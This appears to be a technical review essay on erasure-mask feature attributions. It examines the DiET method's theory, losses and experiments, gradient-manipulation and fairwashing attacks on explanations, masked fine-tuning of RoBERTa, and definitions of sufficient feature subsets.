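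These counts describe ordinary networks, which may be overconfident about a fragment, so they don't directly measure redundancy in the data. They still suggest that the theorem leaves out a large share of natural images.

One of Bhalla and colleagues' own datasets appears to violate the assumption too. They added a faint patch of noise to every healthy chest X-ray in a pneumonia dataset, confirmed that their network relied on the patch, and called the patch the signal and the rest of the X-ray the distractor. But the lungs also show who has pneumonia, so the rest of the X-ray helps predict the label. Under the NeurIPS conditions, the signal should include the informative parts of the lungs, even though the patch alone is a reasonable description of what the network used.

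A mask that shows one sufficient region can still be useful if its reader knows there may be others. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) makes this more modest claim about a model that generates a mask before it classifies an image, describing the masks as showing features sufficient for the prediction, not every feature that contributed to it.

### Freedom away from the data

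The "best possible predictor" is a family of functions that agree on every input that can occur. Srinivas and colleagues point out that optimality doesn't define their behaviour on other inputs. Models A and B from the earlier toy case were both optimal and differed only on inputs containing a zero, which never occurred in the data. Srinivas and colleagues deal with this by assuming a broader data distribution that covers every input, while Bhalla and colleagues use this freedom to pick a predictor that responds well to their fill.

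Some datasets leave the optimal predictor no freedom in how it responds to masked inputs. For example, loan records might consist of yes-or-no entries, coded as 1 and 0, with every combination occurring in the data. Suppose the label depends only on the first entry, which records a past default, and half of applicants have one. Filling erased entries with 0 always produces a record that also occurs in the data, so the optimal predictor's response to it is already fixed. The sparsest mask is empty for an applicant without a default, because erasing everything still leaves a record without a default, while for an applicant with a default it keeps the first entry.

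The masks therefore contain half a feature on average. No fill can lower that average, because a fully erased record can't match both labels. Half the masks don't include the signal, even though the signal is non-redundant and the predictor is optimal and belongs to the class for the zero fill.

### Masks smaller than the signal

The last step of the proof fails for the loan example. Membership in the class sets only an upper limit on the average mask size, but the conclusion also needs a lower limit. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, accept that under their own, similar definition, the explanation is the empty set if a fully masked image gets the same label as the original.

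Letting the predictor behave freely away from the data doesn't solve the problem. In the toy case of models A and B, the signal is $x_1$ alone. The fill that excluded model A from its class, a copy of a typical positive example, works equally well against any optimal predictor and gives masks that average at most 0.5 features. To belong to the class for some $Q$, a predictor must do at least as well with $Q$, so its masks under $Q$ can't show $x_1$ for every input. On this dataset, no optimal predictor in any of these classes recovers the signal for every input, so the theorem is false as literally stated.

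The condition that repaired the class definition also repairs the proof. It admits only fills that never make the model more confident than the kept features justify. Suppose that, under every admitted fill, a mask passes only if it contains the whole signal. Suppose also that the true distractors are an admitted fill and that the signal passes with them. The argument then works as follows:

- Each mask under $Q$ contains the signal, so it is at least as large as the signal.
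- Because the predictor belongs to the class, the average mask under $Q$ is no larger than the average signal.
- The sizes must therefore match on essentially every input, and a mask that contains the signal and has the same size is the signal.

The first point matters because the class definition compares only averages, so masks that were too small for some inputs could otherwise offset masks that were too large for others.

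### The corollary

Bhalla and colleagues add that erasure masks fail to recover the signal for any predictor outside the class. They argue that for such a predictor, some fill other than $Q$ gives smaller masks, so the masks under $Q$ can't be correct.

The corollary doesn't follow from the theorem, because it makes membership necessary for recovery, while the theorem only makes it sufficient. The separate argument for the corollary assumes that a smaller mask is closer to the truth. Model A is a counterexample. Its masks under the zero fill are exactly the signal, but the original definition excludes it because another fill gives smaller, incorrect masks.

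With the repaired definition, a weaker version holds for optimal predictors. If another admitted fill gives smaller masks on average, and every passing mask contains the signal, then the masks under $Q$ must include more than the signal for at least some inputs. Model B's masks, for example, include the uninformative $x_3$. A model outside the class could still have correct masks for other inputs.

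### From the optimal predictor to a trained network

Bhalla and colleagues call their argument asymptotic and expect a highly accurate network to recover the signal approximately, but they give no bound on the error. A network can ignore a weak clue and lose very little accuracy. If the neck improves predictions only slightly beyond what the hump provides, it belongs to the signal, but a good network might never use it. A mask faithful to that network should then leave out the neck. Recovering the signal and describing the model are the same task only when the model uses all the information available.

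A tolerance above zero has a similar effect, because even an optimal predictor's mask can then omit a feature that changes the output only slightly. The proof avoids this by requiring that the output not change at all, which is a severe requirement for a real network. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a network labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small region was enough to keep that label, but the confidence fell to 0.04. The region they found that restored the original confidence, and whose removal changed the label, covered 82% of the image.

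Adding more of the original image can also make a passing mask fail. In another of their examples, a small part of a ladybird photograph kept the label "ladybug", but revealing a few more pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt. So with an ordinary network, even a mask that contains the whole signal might not pass.

The theorem doesn't cover training, which is supposed to remove such behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues state that using $Q$ to fill the masked pixels during tuning ensures that the network ends up in the class for $Q$, but they don't prove it, and their training objective never compares $Q$ with another fill. Finding out how closely the masks of tuned networks match a known signal requires experiments.

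### Shortcuts count as signal

If camels in the dataset usually stand on sand and cows on grass, both versions of the definition count the sand and grass as signal. This helps an engineer looking for shortcuts, because a ground truth restricted to the animal would penalise an attribution for showing that the network relies on sand. The engineer still has to decide whether the cue is legitimate, since the mask marks the sand and the camel's hump in the same way.

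Redundancy weakens this advantage. If the animal and the ground are each enough to determine the label, the sparsest mask shows only the smaller one, so it tends to reveal small shortcuts, such as a watermark, and hide large ones, such as a background. Chockler and colleagues found three separate regions of a photograph that each led a network to label it "racket". Two included part of the racket, and the third was part of the player's shorts, which gave slightly higher confidence than either of the others. An engineer shown only one of the racket regions would have no reason to suspect that the shorts alone could produce the same label.

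## Distractor erasure tuning and its tests

Distractor erasure tuning (DiET) starts with an ordinary trained classifier and produces a retrained copy, along with a mask for each image. The copy should give the same answers as the original, and keep giving them when the fill covers everything outside the mask. Bhalla and colleagues previously called the procedure verifiability tuning (VerT), and used the same losses and reported the same main results under that name.

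### The two losses

The sparsest erasure mask is defined by the number of features it keeps, which is awkward to optimise. Training a neural network depends on knowing how a slight change in each number would affect the result, but a count changes only in whole steps. DiET therefore lets mask entries take values between 0 and 1 during the search, so an entry of 0.3 blends 30% of the original pixel with 70% of the fill. It replaces the count with the sum of the entries, known as the L1 norm.

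DiET also replaces the fixed tolerance $\epsilon$ with a penalty for changing the output. If $f_v$ is the copy and $m(x)$ the mask for image $x$, the loss for the masks is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \|m(x)\|_1 + \lambda_1 \| f_v(x) - f_v(x_s(m(x),q)) \|_1 \Big].$$

The first term is the size of the mask, and the second is how far the output moves when the fill $q$ replaces the rest of the image. The loss for the network's weights keeps the second term and adds the copy's distance from the original network $f_b$:

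$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weights}} = \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \| f_v(x) - f_v(x_s(m(x),q)) \|_1 + \lambda_2 \| f_b(x) - f_v(x) \|_1 \Big].$$

The last term rules out the constant classifier, which would otherwise reach a loss of zero. Neither loss uses the correct labels, because the copy learns from the original's probabilities.

Bhalla and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 1. Probabilities can change by a total of at most 2, so if the mask size were a plain sum over hundreds of entries, an empty mask would always have a lower loss than one that kept three entries. The setting makes sense if the size is an average over the entries, or if the search stops early. Either way, the procedure sets no fixed limit on how much the final mask can change an image's output. It accepts a change of 0.01 for one image and 0.3 for another if the average loss is low.

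### One round of tuning

DiET begins with an exact copy of the original model and masks that keep everything. Each iteration adjusts the masks while the weights stay fixed, rounds the masks to ones and zeros, then adjusts the weights while the masks stay fixed.

Suppose the original model gives a photograph a 0.97 probability of "camel" and 0.03 of "cow", and sky fills 40% of the photograph. The mask size is an average over the picture, so erasing a tenth of the picture reduces it by 0.1.

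1. **Masks.** Greying the upper half of the sky saves 0.20. It lowers "camel" to 0.90, which moves the two probabilities by a total of 0.14, so the saving is worth it. Greying the lower half as well would save another 0.20 but lower "camel" to 0.67, adding 0.46 to the movement. The search therefore erases only the upper half. (In practice it adjusts all the entries together by gradient descent, without trying out regions.)
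2. **Rounding.** The entries for the upper sky have fallen close to 0 and become exactly 0. The others become 1.
3. **Weights.** The weight loss starts at 0.14, all from the output change, because the copy still matches the original. After some training, the copy gives "camel" 0.96 on the intact photograph and 0.95 on the masked one. The output change is now 0.02 and the distance from the original is 0.02, for a total of 0.04.

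In the next round, grey sky affects the copy less. Greying the lower half might now lower "camel" only to 0.91, so the search erases that half too. The masks and the network keep adapting to each other, but the erasing should stop when it reaches the animal. If the fill covers every distinguishing part of a cow and a camel, the two masked pictures look the same, and no setting of the weights can give "cow" for one and "camel" for the other. This assumes that the outline of the grey region doesn't reveal the animal.

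Rounding all the mask entries at once would make training unstable, because many would change abruptly together. DiET instead rounds them a few at a time, a method borrowed from network pruning, which removes a network's weights in the same way. A schedule gradually raises the sparsity required of the masks at each round, so it helps determine their final size.

The masks are also coarser than the images. With a reduction factor of 8 on each side, a 224 by 224 pixel photograph has a 28 by 28 mask, and each entry controls an 8 by 8 block of pixels. Of the factors that Bhalla and colleagues tried, 8 did best on the erasure test. Larger blocks are easier for people to read, but they covered up informative pixels.

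DiET has no separate network that produces masks, so explaining a new image requires running the mask search again with the weights fixed. Tuning may not require the full training set. On one task, Bhalla and colleagues tuned a copy of the model on 1,500 unlabelled images instead of the 8,835 used to train the original. With the least important 90% of each test image masked, the copy's accuracy was 96.2%, compared with 97.7% after tuning on the full set. With 98% masked, the figures were 69.1% and 73.8%.

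### Three tasks with known or planted clues

All the experiments used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on one of three tasks. Every original network reached at least 96% accuracy.

- **Hard MNIST** places a handwritten digit somewhere on a coloured background, among smaller digits and patches of noise. Bhalla and colleagues took the pixels of the large digit as the signal.
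- **Chest X-rays** show either pneumonia or healthy lungs, and every healthy one has the faint planted patch described earlier. When the experimenters moved the patch to the pneumonia images, the original network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%.
- **CelebA** consists of photographs of celebrities, which the network sorted into dark, blonde and grey hair. The experimenters made glasses a clue to dark hair. The full signal is unknown because real photographs can contain other clues.

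During tuning, the fill was a flat colour drawn at random from around the dataset's average, while the evaluations always used the average itself. Changing the spread of the random colours made little difference on Hard MNIST, but all these fills were flat colours centred on the same average, so this is weak evidence about blurring or realistic replacements.

### Overlap with the known signal

For the two tasks with a known signal, Bhalla and colleagues measured how much the attributions overlapped with that signal. If the signal had $n$ pixels, they took the $n$ highest-ranked pixels from each method and divided the number that were also in the signal by the total number of pixels in either set. A score of 1 means a perfect match. They compared DiET with gradient-based methods applied to the original network, and later repeated the test on networks they had trained to have misleading gradients.

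| Method | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays | Hard MNIST, manipulated | Chest X-rays, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 | 0.454 | 0.631 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 | 0.333 | 0.004 |
| GradCAM | 0.295 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 | 0.158 | 0.000 |
| Plain gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The ratio is lower than the share of pixels a method found. Because the two sets are the same size, 0.461 means that DiET found about 63% of the digit's pixels, and 0.389 means that FullGrad found about 56%. On the X-rays, DiET found about 90% of the patch and FullGrad about 69%. DiET's advantage on Hard MNIST is therefore modest, and it is smaller than the variation between images, which has a standard deviation of 0.08 for DiET and 0.10 for FullGrad. Bhalla and colleagues did not report the variation between training runs, which would show how much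 of the advantage was due to chance.

Overlap is the more independent check in these experiments because the tuning doesn't use the correct masks. But each method is given the number of pixels to select, so the score doesn't test whether DiET's own masks are the right size. On Hard MNIST, a network might also recognise a digit from a few strokes, in which case a faithful mask would leave out part of the digit and score lower. The X-ray score is easier to interpret because moving the patch had already shown what the original network relied on. However, a compact patch favours a method that selects pixels in blocks over methods that rank single pixels.

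Bhalla and colleagues also compared DiET with a B-cos network, whose architecture makes each output a weighted sum of the input pixels, so people can read the explanation from the weights. The two scored about the same on Hard MNIST, 0.465 for B-cos and 0.461 for DiET. The B-cos network did not train successfully on the X-rays. SHAP scored only 0.036 on Hard MNIST and 0.016 on the X-rays.

### Results on the erasure test

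The main erasure test masks the pixels that each method ranks lowest and measures how accurate the network remains. The test uses DiET's scores before rounding, because ones and zeros don't give a ranking. DiET's masks on the tuned network beat all the gradient methods on all three tasks. They also clearly beat B-cos, although the two methods tied on overlap.

This result is weaker than the overlap scores because the test is almost the same as the training objective. DiET trains the copy to keep its output when a flat colour near the average replaces the unimportant pixels, and the test replaces them with the average. B-cos had no such training, so its worse result shows that it reacts to flat patches but not that its explanations highlight the wrong pixels. That reaction still matters to someone who wants to check its explanations by erasure.

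Bhalla and colleagues also ran the test with the correct masks, to separate the network's robustness from the quality of the attributions. On Hard MNIST, replacing everything except the digit changed the tuned network's output by 0.027 on average, compared with 0.107 for the original network. The change was 0.167 for a third network, trained with random parts of its input removed, so that training did not help. On the X-rays, the figures for the tuned, original and third networks were 0.0009, 0.0032 and 0.0536 respectively. Tuning made the output more stable on both tasks, but the original X-ray network's output barely changed even without it, so that task is a poor demonstration of the problem DiET is meant to solve.

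CelebA has no correct masks, so there the experimenters compared three ways of covering the same share of the image. They covered the pixels that DiET ranked lowest, those it ranked highest, or a random selection. The tuned network's accuracy was as follows:

| Share covered | Lowest-ranked pixels | Highest-ranked pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.1% | 77.2% | 96.5% |
| 40% | 96.7% | 56.9% | 93.5% |
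| 60% | 96.7% | 39.2% | 82.6% |
| 80% | 96.0% | 33.9% | 58.7% |

This adds the comprehensiveness half of the erasure test, which the definition of the sparsest mask leaves out. In the random column, which is a useful control, covering 40% had little effect on the network, so the fill alone is unlikely to explain the drop to 56.9% when it covered the top-ranked 40%. However, the copy was tuned on inputs with missing distractors but not on inputs with missing signal, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar inputs.

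The experiment is evidence that the tuned network makes little use of pixels outside the marked regions. Bhalla and colleagues go further and conclude that, for the tuned models, these pixels contain no information about the label. Testing this would require training a new network on those pixels alone.

The CelebA masks revealed clues that nobody had planted. For grey hair, they marked wrinkles and bow ties as well as the hair. For blonde hair, they marked the hair, while the gradient methods highlighted the eyes.

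### Networks with misleading gradients

The manipulated networks are trained with a method that Heo, Joo and Moon published in 2019. It adds a training term that pushes the gradients towards an arbitrary patch in the top left corner of every image. Gradient maps then highlight that corner, while the network stays as accurate as before.

In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) showed why this is possible. Real data usually occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, and ordinary training determines how the output changes only in directions that stay within that part. A gradient also depends on the other directions. They proved that any classifier can be replaced by another that gives the same outputs on all the data but has almost any gradient explanation its designer wants.

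Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income. Since $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights then become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so a gradient explanation makes gender look negligible.

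An erasure mask can give the right explanation despite this trick. If average income and average taxes replace the real values, the added quantity is still zero. Keeping only gender then leaves the score almost unchanged, so the mask shows only gender. This works because the averages preserve the relation between income and taxes. A fill that drew the two independently would break that relation, and the mask would have to keep all three features.

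DiET's overlap scores were similarly robust to the manipulation. On Hard MNIST, its score hardly changed. On the X-rays, it fell from 0.821 to 0.631, while FullGrad's fell from 0.528 to 0.004. However, the attack targeted gradients, and an attacker who knew about DiET could try to make the original model respond to the fill or to masked images instead. Because DiET retrains the network before explaining it, these scores may also describe a copy in which some of the manipulation has been undone.

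### Which network do the masks explain?

Bhalla and colleagues describe the tuned networks as close approximations of the originals "they are intended to explain". Their main evidence is that each tuned network chose the same label as its original for 99.6% of Hard MNIST images, 100% of the X-rays and 99.5% of the CelebA photographs. When the tuned network saw only the masked images, it still matched the original's labels on the full images 98.7%, 100% and 97.5% of the time.

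Other parts of the design also support them. The copy has the original's architecture, starts with its weights, and is trained to match its probabilities, not just its top label. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) studied distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce a "teacher" network's outputs. In a simple two-dimensional case, matching the teacher's probabilities moved the student's decision boundary towards the teacher's, because the probabilities show how far each point is from that boundary.

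The X-rays provide more direct evidence. Moving the patch showed that the original network relied on it, and DiET's masks for the tuned copy marked the patch, so in this case they identified what the original used. Bhalla and colleagues also tested DiET's masks on the original networks, where they generally did better than the gradient-based attributions.

But agreement on outputs doesn't establish this in general. Rudin warned that a model can reproduce another's predictions almost perfectly while using completely different features. She proposed calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

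DiET's own losses can cause such a change. Suppose every camel in the data stands on sand, and the original model relies on both the hump and the sand. It gives "camel" 0.97 when both are visible, but only 0.75 when the hump alone is visible. A faithful mask for the original should show both. But the mask loss rewards erasing the sand if it covers enough of the picture, and the weight loss then trains the copy to give 0.97 from the hump alone. Every unmasked camel photograph contains both clues, so the copy still agrees with the original on all of them, and both losses are satisfied. The final mask shows only the hump. This is correct for the copy, but an engineer who used the mask to check the original would miss that the original depends on sand.

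There is evidence of a similar gap in distillation. In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) used photographs in which waterbirds always appeared on water and land birds on land. They trained students to match the outputs of a teacher that they had guided in earlier work to rely on the birds instead of the backgrounds. On test pictures with the backgrounds swapped, four kinds of student agreed with the teacher only 55.5% to 59.0% of the time, which is not much better than chance with two labels. The students were right on only 20.5% to 27.5% of these pictures, which suggests that they had mostly learned to rely on the background.

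These students had different architectures and did not start as copies of the teacher, so DiET's networks should stay closer to their originals. The teacher was also an imperfect reference, since the figures imply that it was wrong on at least a third of the swapped pictures. Longer training and blending pairs of training images both increased agreement with the teacher. Training the students to match the teacher's explanations as well as its outputs also increased agreement, to between 64.4% and 68.7%. DiET has no term for matching explanations, and adding one would make little sense because the method is based on the premise that the original's explanations are unreliable.

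Using the same architecture helps, but how much is uncertain. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP attributions was below 0.5. Models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models, disagreed most, while models of the same type trained on the same data split agreed perfectly. This favours Bhalla and colleagues, whose copies are the same type of model as the originals. But Thackshanaramana notes that some of the variation among neural networks falls outside the theory. DiET also deliberately changes how the copy responds to erasure, and erasure masks and SHAP both measure that response.

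*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that low agreement between attributions isn't conclusive either, because it doesn't prove that the models work differently. Similar mask sizes wouldn't settle whether they do. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) found that distilled students used about 60 internal features per image, close to their teachers' 59 and below the 71 of networks trained without a teacher, but these counts don't show whether the students and teachers used the same features.

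DiET's robustness results show that the tuned network and the original can often disagree on unfamiliar inputs. They gave the same label on 99.6% of clean Hard MNIST images. With strong random noise added, the tuned network was right 61% of the time and the original 17.6%, so they can have agreed on at most 57% of the noisy images. The tuned network's higher accuracy is welcome, but agreement on clean images can't show how the original would respond to altered ones.

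When the original model is the one to be explained, DiET's masks are best treated as suggestions to test on it. If the original keeps its output when given only the hump, then the hump is enough for it under that fill. If the output changes, it is again unclear whether the original relied on the sand or reacted to the grey. Pictures of camels on grass would help to settle this, and would also show whether the tuned copy relies on the same clues, as moving the patch did for the original X-ray network.

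The attribution is secure only for the tuned network, and only as far as its masks pass the tests. The simplest solution is to deploy the tuned network and retire the original. The masks then describe the model that makes the decisions, and close agreement between the two networks shows that the replacement performs almost as well on familiar data. If a bank instead kept the original and gave applicants the tuned network's masks, it would be explaining its decisions with a different model. A dishonest bank could exploit this. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) studies attacks that search for a readable model whose predictions closely match a black box's but which scores better on a fairness measure.

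The masks describe the tuned model, not the task, even when that model replaces the original. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model from a set of equally good ones, and another training run could produce a different model. Bhalla and colleagues similarly warn engineers that even if DiET finds no misleading clue in a dataset, a different network may still learn one.

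### Successors and missing replications

Some later methods avoid the question by having no separate original. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, train one network to produce both a prediction and a mask. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \xi \mathcal{L}_{\text{card}}.$$

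The first part penalises wrong labels. The second runs the network again on the masked input and penalises any change from the label it gave the full input. The third is the L1 size of the mask, as in DiET. The network produces the label and the mask from a shared set of layers, so a new image needs no separate search, and the explanation comes from the same network as the prediction. This approach can't preserve an existing model's behaviour, because it learns from the labels and has no term for matching an earlier network.

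*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* describes its masks for medical images as faithful by nature to a model's prediction from the masked image, and tests separately whether they suit the same model's prediction from the full image. The masks outperformed covering the image piece by piece on the overall measures, though their advantage appeared only after about 20% of the pixels had been removed or added. In many of these images, the black background already accounts for much of the required sparsity, so a small mask isn't necessarily selective.

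The problem that motivated DiET persists. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that detects a brain tumour in a clean image but fails when irrelevant parts are masked. It also points out that many models are now complete black boxes, such as language models available only through a provider's interface. Customers of those models can't use DiET because they have neither the weights nor the training data.

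No independent group appears to have published a replication of DiET's results, so the evidence for the procedure still comes from one team's experiments on three small image tasks. Replications may be scarce partly because explainability research tends to reward new methods. Srinivas (2026), one of DiET's inventors, reports in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that most accepted explainability papers at three leading conferences propose new methods, while very few address definitions, evaluations or applications. Srinivas adds that the field still has no agreed standard for evaluating feature attributions, and that the team's own papers don't necessarily meet the criteria it now recommends.

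## Which masked inputs to train on

DiET trains a network on one mask per image, the best its search can find. Bhalla and colleagues chose this deliberately because they expect training on many candidate masks to lower accuracy, and training on only the best one to leave the network more flexible. The drawback is that the network isn't trained on any other mask. If an auditor suspects that it relies on a different part of the photograph and covers everything else to check, the masked photograph may again be out of distribution.

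Two other procedures train on different masks. Masked fine-tuning hides words at random, while sufficient subset training hides the features that the network itself marks as unnecessary. The choice of mask affects how much compute training takes and which questions about the trained model have meaningful answers.

### Hiding words at random

Madsen and colleagues introduced masked fine-tuning in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* and applied it to RoBERTa, an older language model trained to fill in missing tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A special mask token replaces each missing one, so RoBERTa already has some ability to handle gaps before fine-tuning. But models of this kind usually learn from text with 12% or 15% of the tokens masked, while an erasure test masks anywhere from none to all of them. Developers then fine-tune the model for a task such as classifying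 reviews, normally without masks, and it may lose some of its ability to handle masked text.

Masked fine-tuning leaves half of each training batch unchanged. For each text in the other half, it draws a masking rate $r$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then masks each token with probability $r$. The model learns to predict the correct label for both halves. In a text of $n$ tokens, the chance of masking one particular set of $k$ tokens and no others is

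$$\int_0^1 r^k (1-r)^{n-k}\, dr = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Every number of masked tokens is therefore equally likely, as are all sets of the same size. But in a 20-token sentence, a particular set of five comes up only about once in 326,000 draws. Training covers every level of masking, but most of the masks used in the test will be new to the model, so it has to generalise to them.

The unmasked half is there to protect ordinary performance. When Madsen and colleagues masked every training text, performance fell and training often failed to converge. With the half-and-half mixture, performance held up across 16 datasets, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. On two artificial question-answering tasks, some runs of the larger RoBERTa model still failed, up to three out of five.

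### Checking that masked texts are familiar

A simple check is to mask every token, so that only the text's length is left. A model that treats the mask token as missing information should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. RoBERTa did worse than this after ordinary fine-tuning, so the masks were misleading it. After masked fine-tuning, it matched this baseline.

For partly masked texts nobody knows what the right performance would be, so Madsen and colleagues looked inside the model with a statistical test called MaSF. It works as follows:

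1. Run the model on randomly masked validation texts. For each internal unit, record its largest value anywhere in each text.
2. Run the model on a new masked text and find how unusual each unit's largest value $z$ is. The p-value is the smaller of $P(Z \le z)$ and $1 - P(Z \le z)$, where $Z$ stands for the recorded values.
3. Combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method. This sorts the $N$ values from smallest to largest, $q_1, \dots, q_N$, and takes the minimum of $N q_i / i$. Then combine the layers by Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of their p-values.
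4. Combine the results for all the test texts by Simes's method again.

A model has thousands of internal units, so a few will look extreme by chance, and Simes's method allows for this. If the smallest of 1,000 p-values is 0.001, its term in the formula is $1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1$, which is no evidence that the text is unfamiliar. If the smallest is 0.00001, the term is 0.01, which suggests that it is.

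In the test texts, Madsen and colleagues masked the words that each attribution method ranked highest rather than random words, because removing the most important words from every text could create inputs unlike the randomly masked ones in training. After masked fine-tuning, these texts consistently passed the test at the 5% level. After ordinary fine-tuning they did not, except on a small dataset whose training may have been too short to make the model forget the mask token. One of the artificial tasks, bAbI-2, failed the test when every token was masked, which Madsen and colleagues blame on the scarcity of fully masked texts among the validation examples.

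Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The test's starting assumption is that a text is in distribution, and it can only find evidence against this, so it can't prove that the text is in distribution, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. It also checks the units' values, not whether the model's answer is sensible.

Exposure to masks in training doesn't guarantee sensible answers either. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) studied diffusion language models, which write by filling in mask tokens and so are exposed to them throughout training. Extra mask tokens still made these models worse at using the information in their input. Further training with a loss designed to make the number of masks irrelevant reduced the problem but slightly lowered performance. The study added masks to a text rather than replacing its words with them, so the result doesn't carry over directly to RoBERTa.

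### Scores for attributions

If a model can handle masked inputs, the erasure test doesn't require retraining it. Madsen and colleagues mask the 10% of tokens that an attribution ranks highest, recompute the attribution on the masked text, mask another 10%, and continue until every token is masked. Recomputing accounts for redundant clues. If "wonderful" and "superb" are each enough to determine a review's label, the importance of "superb" may appear only once "wonderful" is masked.

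The faithfulness score is the average gap between the model's performance under this masking and under random masking. A relative version divides this gap by the gap for a hypothetical explanation whose first step already reduces performance to the level of a fully masked text. The table gives results for the smaller RoBERTa model on SST2, a set of sentences with positive or negative sentiment, and bAbI-2, a set of questions about short artificial stories.

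| Attribution method | SST2, gap in points | SST2, relative | bAbI-2, gap in points | bAbI-2, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12.2 | 40.4% | 28.5 | 96.3% |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 16.6 | 54.9% | 28.5 | 96.3% |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 171.3% | 40.2 | 136.0% |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 187.3% | 41.1 | 139.2% |

Leave-one-out masks each token by itself and records the change in the output. Its unsigned version ranks tokens by the size of the change, and its signed version puts tokens that support the label first and tokens that oppose it last. Beam search builds a masking order one token at a time. At each step it tries every remaining token and keeps the ten orders that have done the most damage so far.

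Madsen and colleagues conclude that masking-based methods are the most faithful, but most of these methods' lead comes from keeping the sign of the importance scores. Without the sign, leave-one-out is only moderately better than the gradient on SST2 and no better on bAbI-2. A signed method can remove the words that support a label and leave those that oppose it, which pushes the model towards the wrong label, so its relative score can exceed 100%. The model is 94% accurate on intact SST2 sentences, so a gap of 56.4 points means its accuracy under beam search averaged less than 38%, worse than guessing between two labels. Madsen and colleagues accept that comparing signed with unsigned methods may be unfair. Keeping the sign does not guarantee a good score, since multiplying the gradient by the input and keeping the sign did worse than random masking on SST2, with a relative score of −12.2%.

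### Measurable and explainable models

Madsen and colleagues call the result a faithfulness measurable model. An explainable model, such as a short list of rules, comes with its explanation, whereas a measurable model comes only with a way to grade explanations from elsewhere, and a good explanation may not exist. If a model's answer depends on interactions among all the words in a review, every short explanation may deserve a poor score on an erasure test. Training on masked text meets the training condition in the definition of faithfulness from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The other condition, that an attribution predict the effects of the alterations within a set tolerance, must still be tested for each attribution.

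A measurable model makes it practical to search for explanations with good grades, because testing each mask takes a single run. Under ROAR, each masked dataset needs a newly trained model, so trying thousands of masks for one sentence is infeasible. For a text of $T$ tokens, beam search with ten candidate orders needs at most about $10T^2$ runs, or 100,000 for 100 tokens. This is still slow. The search took nearly 21 hours on the 1,000 test stories in bAbI-2, compared with two minutes for gradients, and was not feasible for long film reviews. Beam search also doesn't always find the best explanations. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, signed leave-one-out had a larger gap than beam search, 26.3 points against 21.2.

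Beam search also chooses its explanations using the same erasure test that is later used to score them. Its high scores show that the search works, but they are not independent evidence that the test measures what people want from an explanation.

Madsen and colleagues further claim that masked fine-tuning makes attributions more faithful, but they acknowledge that they can't test this directly by comparing the same attributions with and without it. Without masked fine-tuning, the masked texts are out of distribution and the score is invalid. They instead use earlier results from a version of ROAR that recomputes the attribution at each step. In those results, gradients had relative scores of 26.1% on SST2 and 57.8% on bAbI-2, compared with 40.4% and 96.3% after masked fine-tuning. But ROAR leaks the label and evaluates retrained models, so the difference may come from the measurement. It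 is still unknown whether ordinary RoBERTa has worse explanations or only ones that can't be scored.

### Three kinds of sufficiency

Bassan and colleagues object that random masking leaves open which features to hide and how many, so it may hide critical ones and harm the model. They propose sufficient subset training instead, in which the network picks a subset of features that is sufficient for its prediction. They give three definitions of "sufficient", which differ in what replaces the other features.

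Suppose a lender approves any application that passes at least two of three checks. Each check is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. One applicant has passed all three.

- **Baseline sufficiency** puts one fixed set of values in place of the missing features and requires the label to stay the same. If the fill is all zeros, the explanation must keep two checks. If it is all ones, it can be empty.
- **Probabilistic sufficiency** draws the missing values from a distribution and requires the label to stay the same with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the missing checks are coin flips and $\delta = 0.25$, one check is enough, because there is a three-in-four chance that at least one of the other two is a pass.
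- **Robust sufficiency** requires the label to stay the same for every permitted value of the missing features. If each check may be a 0 or a 1, the explanation must keep two. For images, the permitted values usually lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original ones.

All three of Bassan and colleagues' definitions of sufficiency depend only on the top label, whereas the sparsest erasure mask also limits how far the probabilities move. If covering the sky lowers the probability of "camel" from 0.97 to 0.55, "camel" is still the top label, so the rest of the photograph is sufficient under their definitions, but it fails an erasure test with a tolerance of 0.1.

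### Why the smallest subset is hard to find

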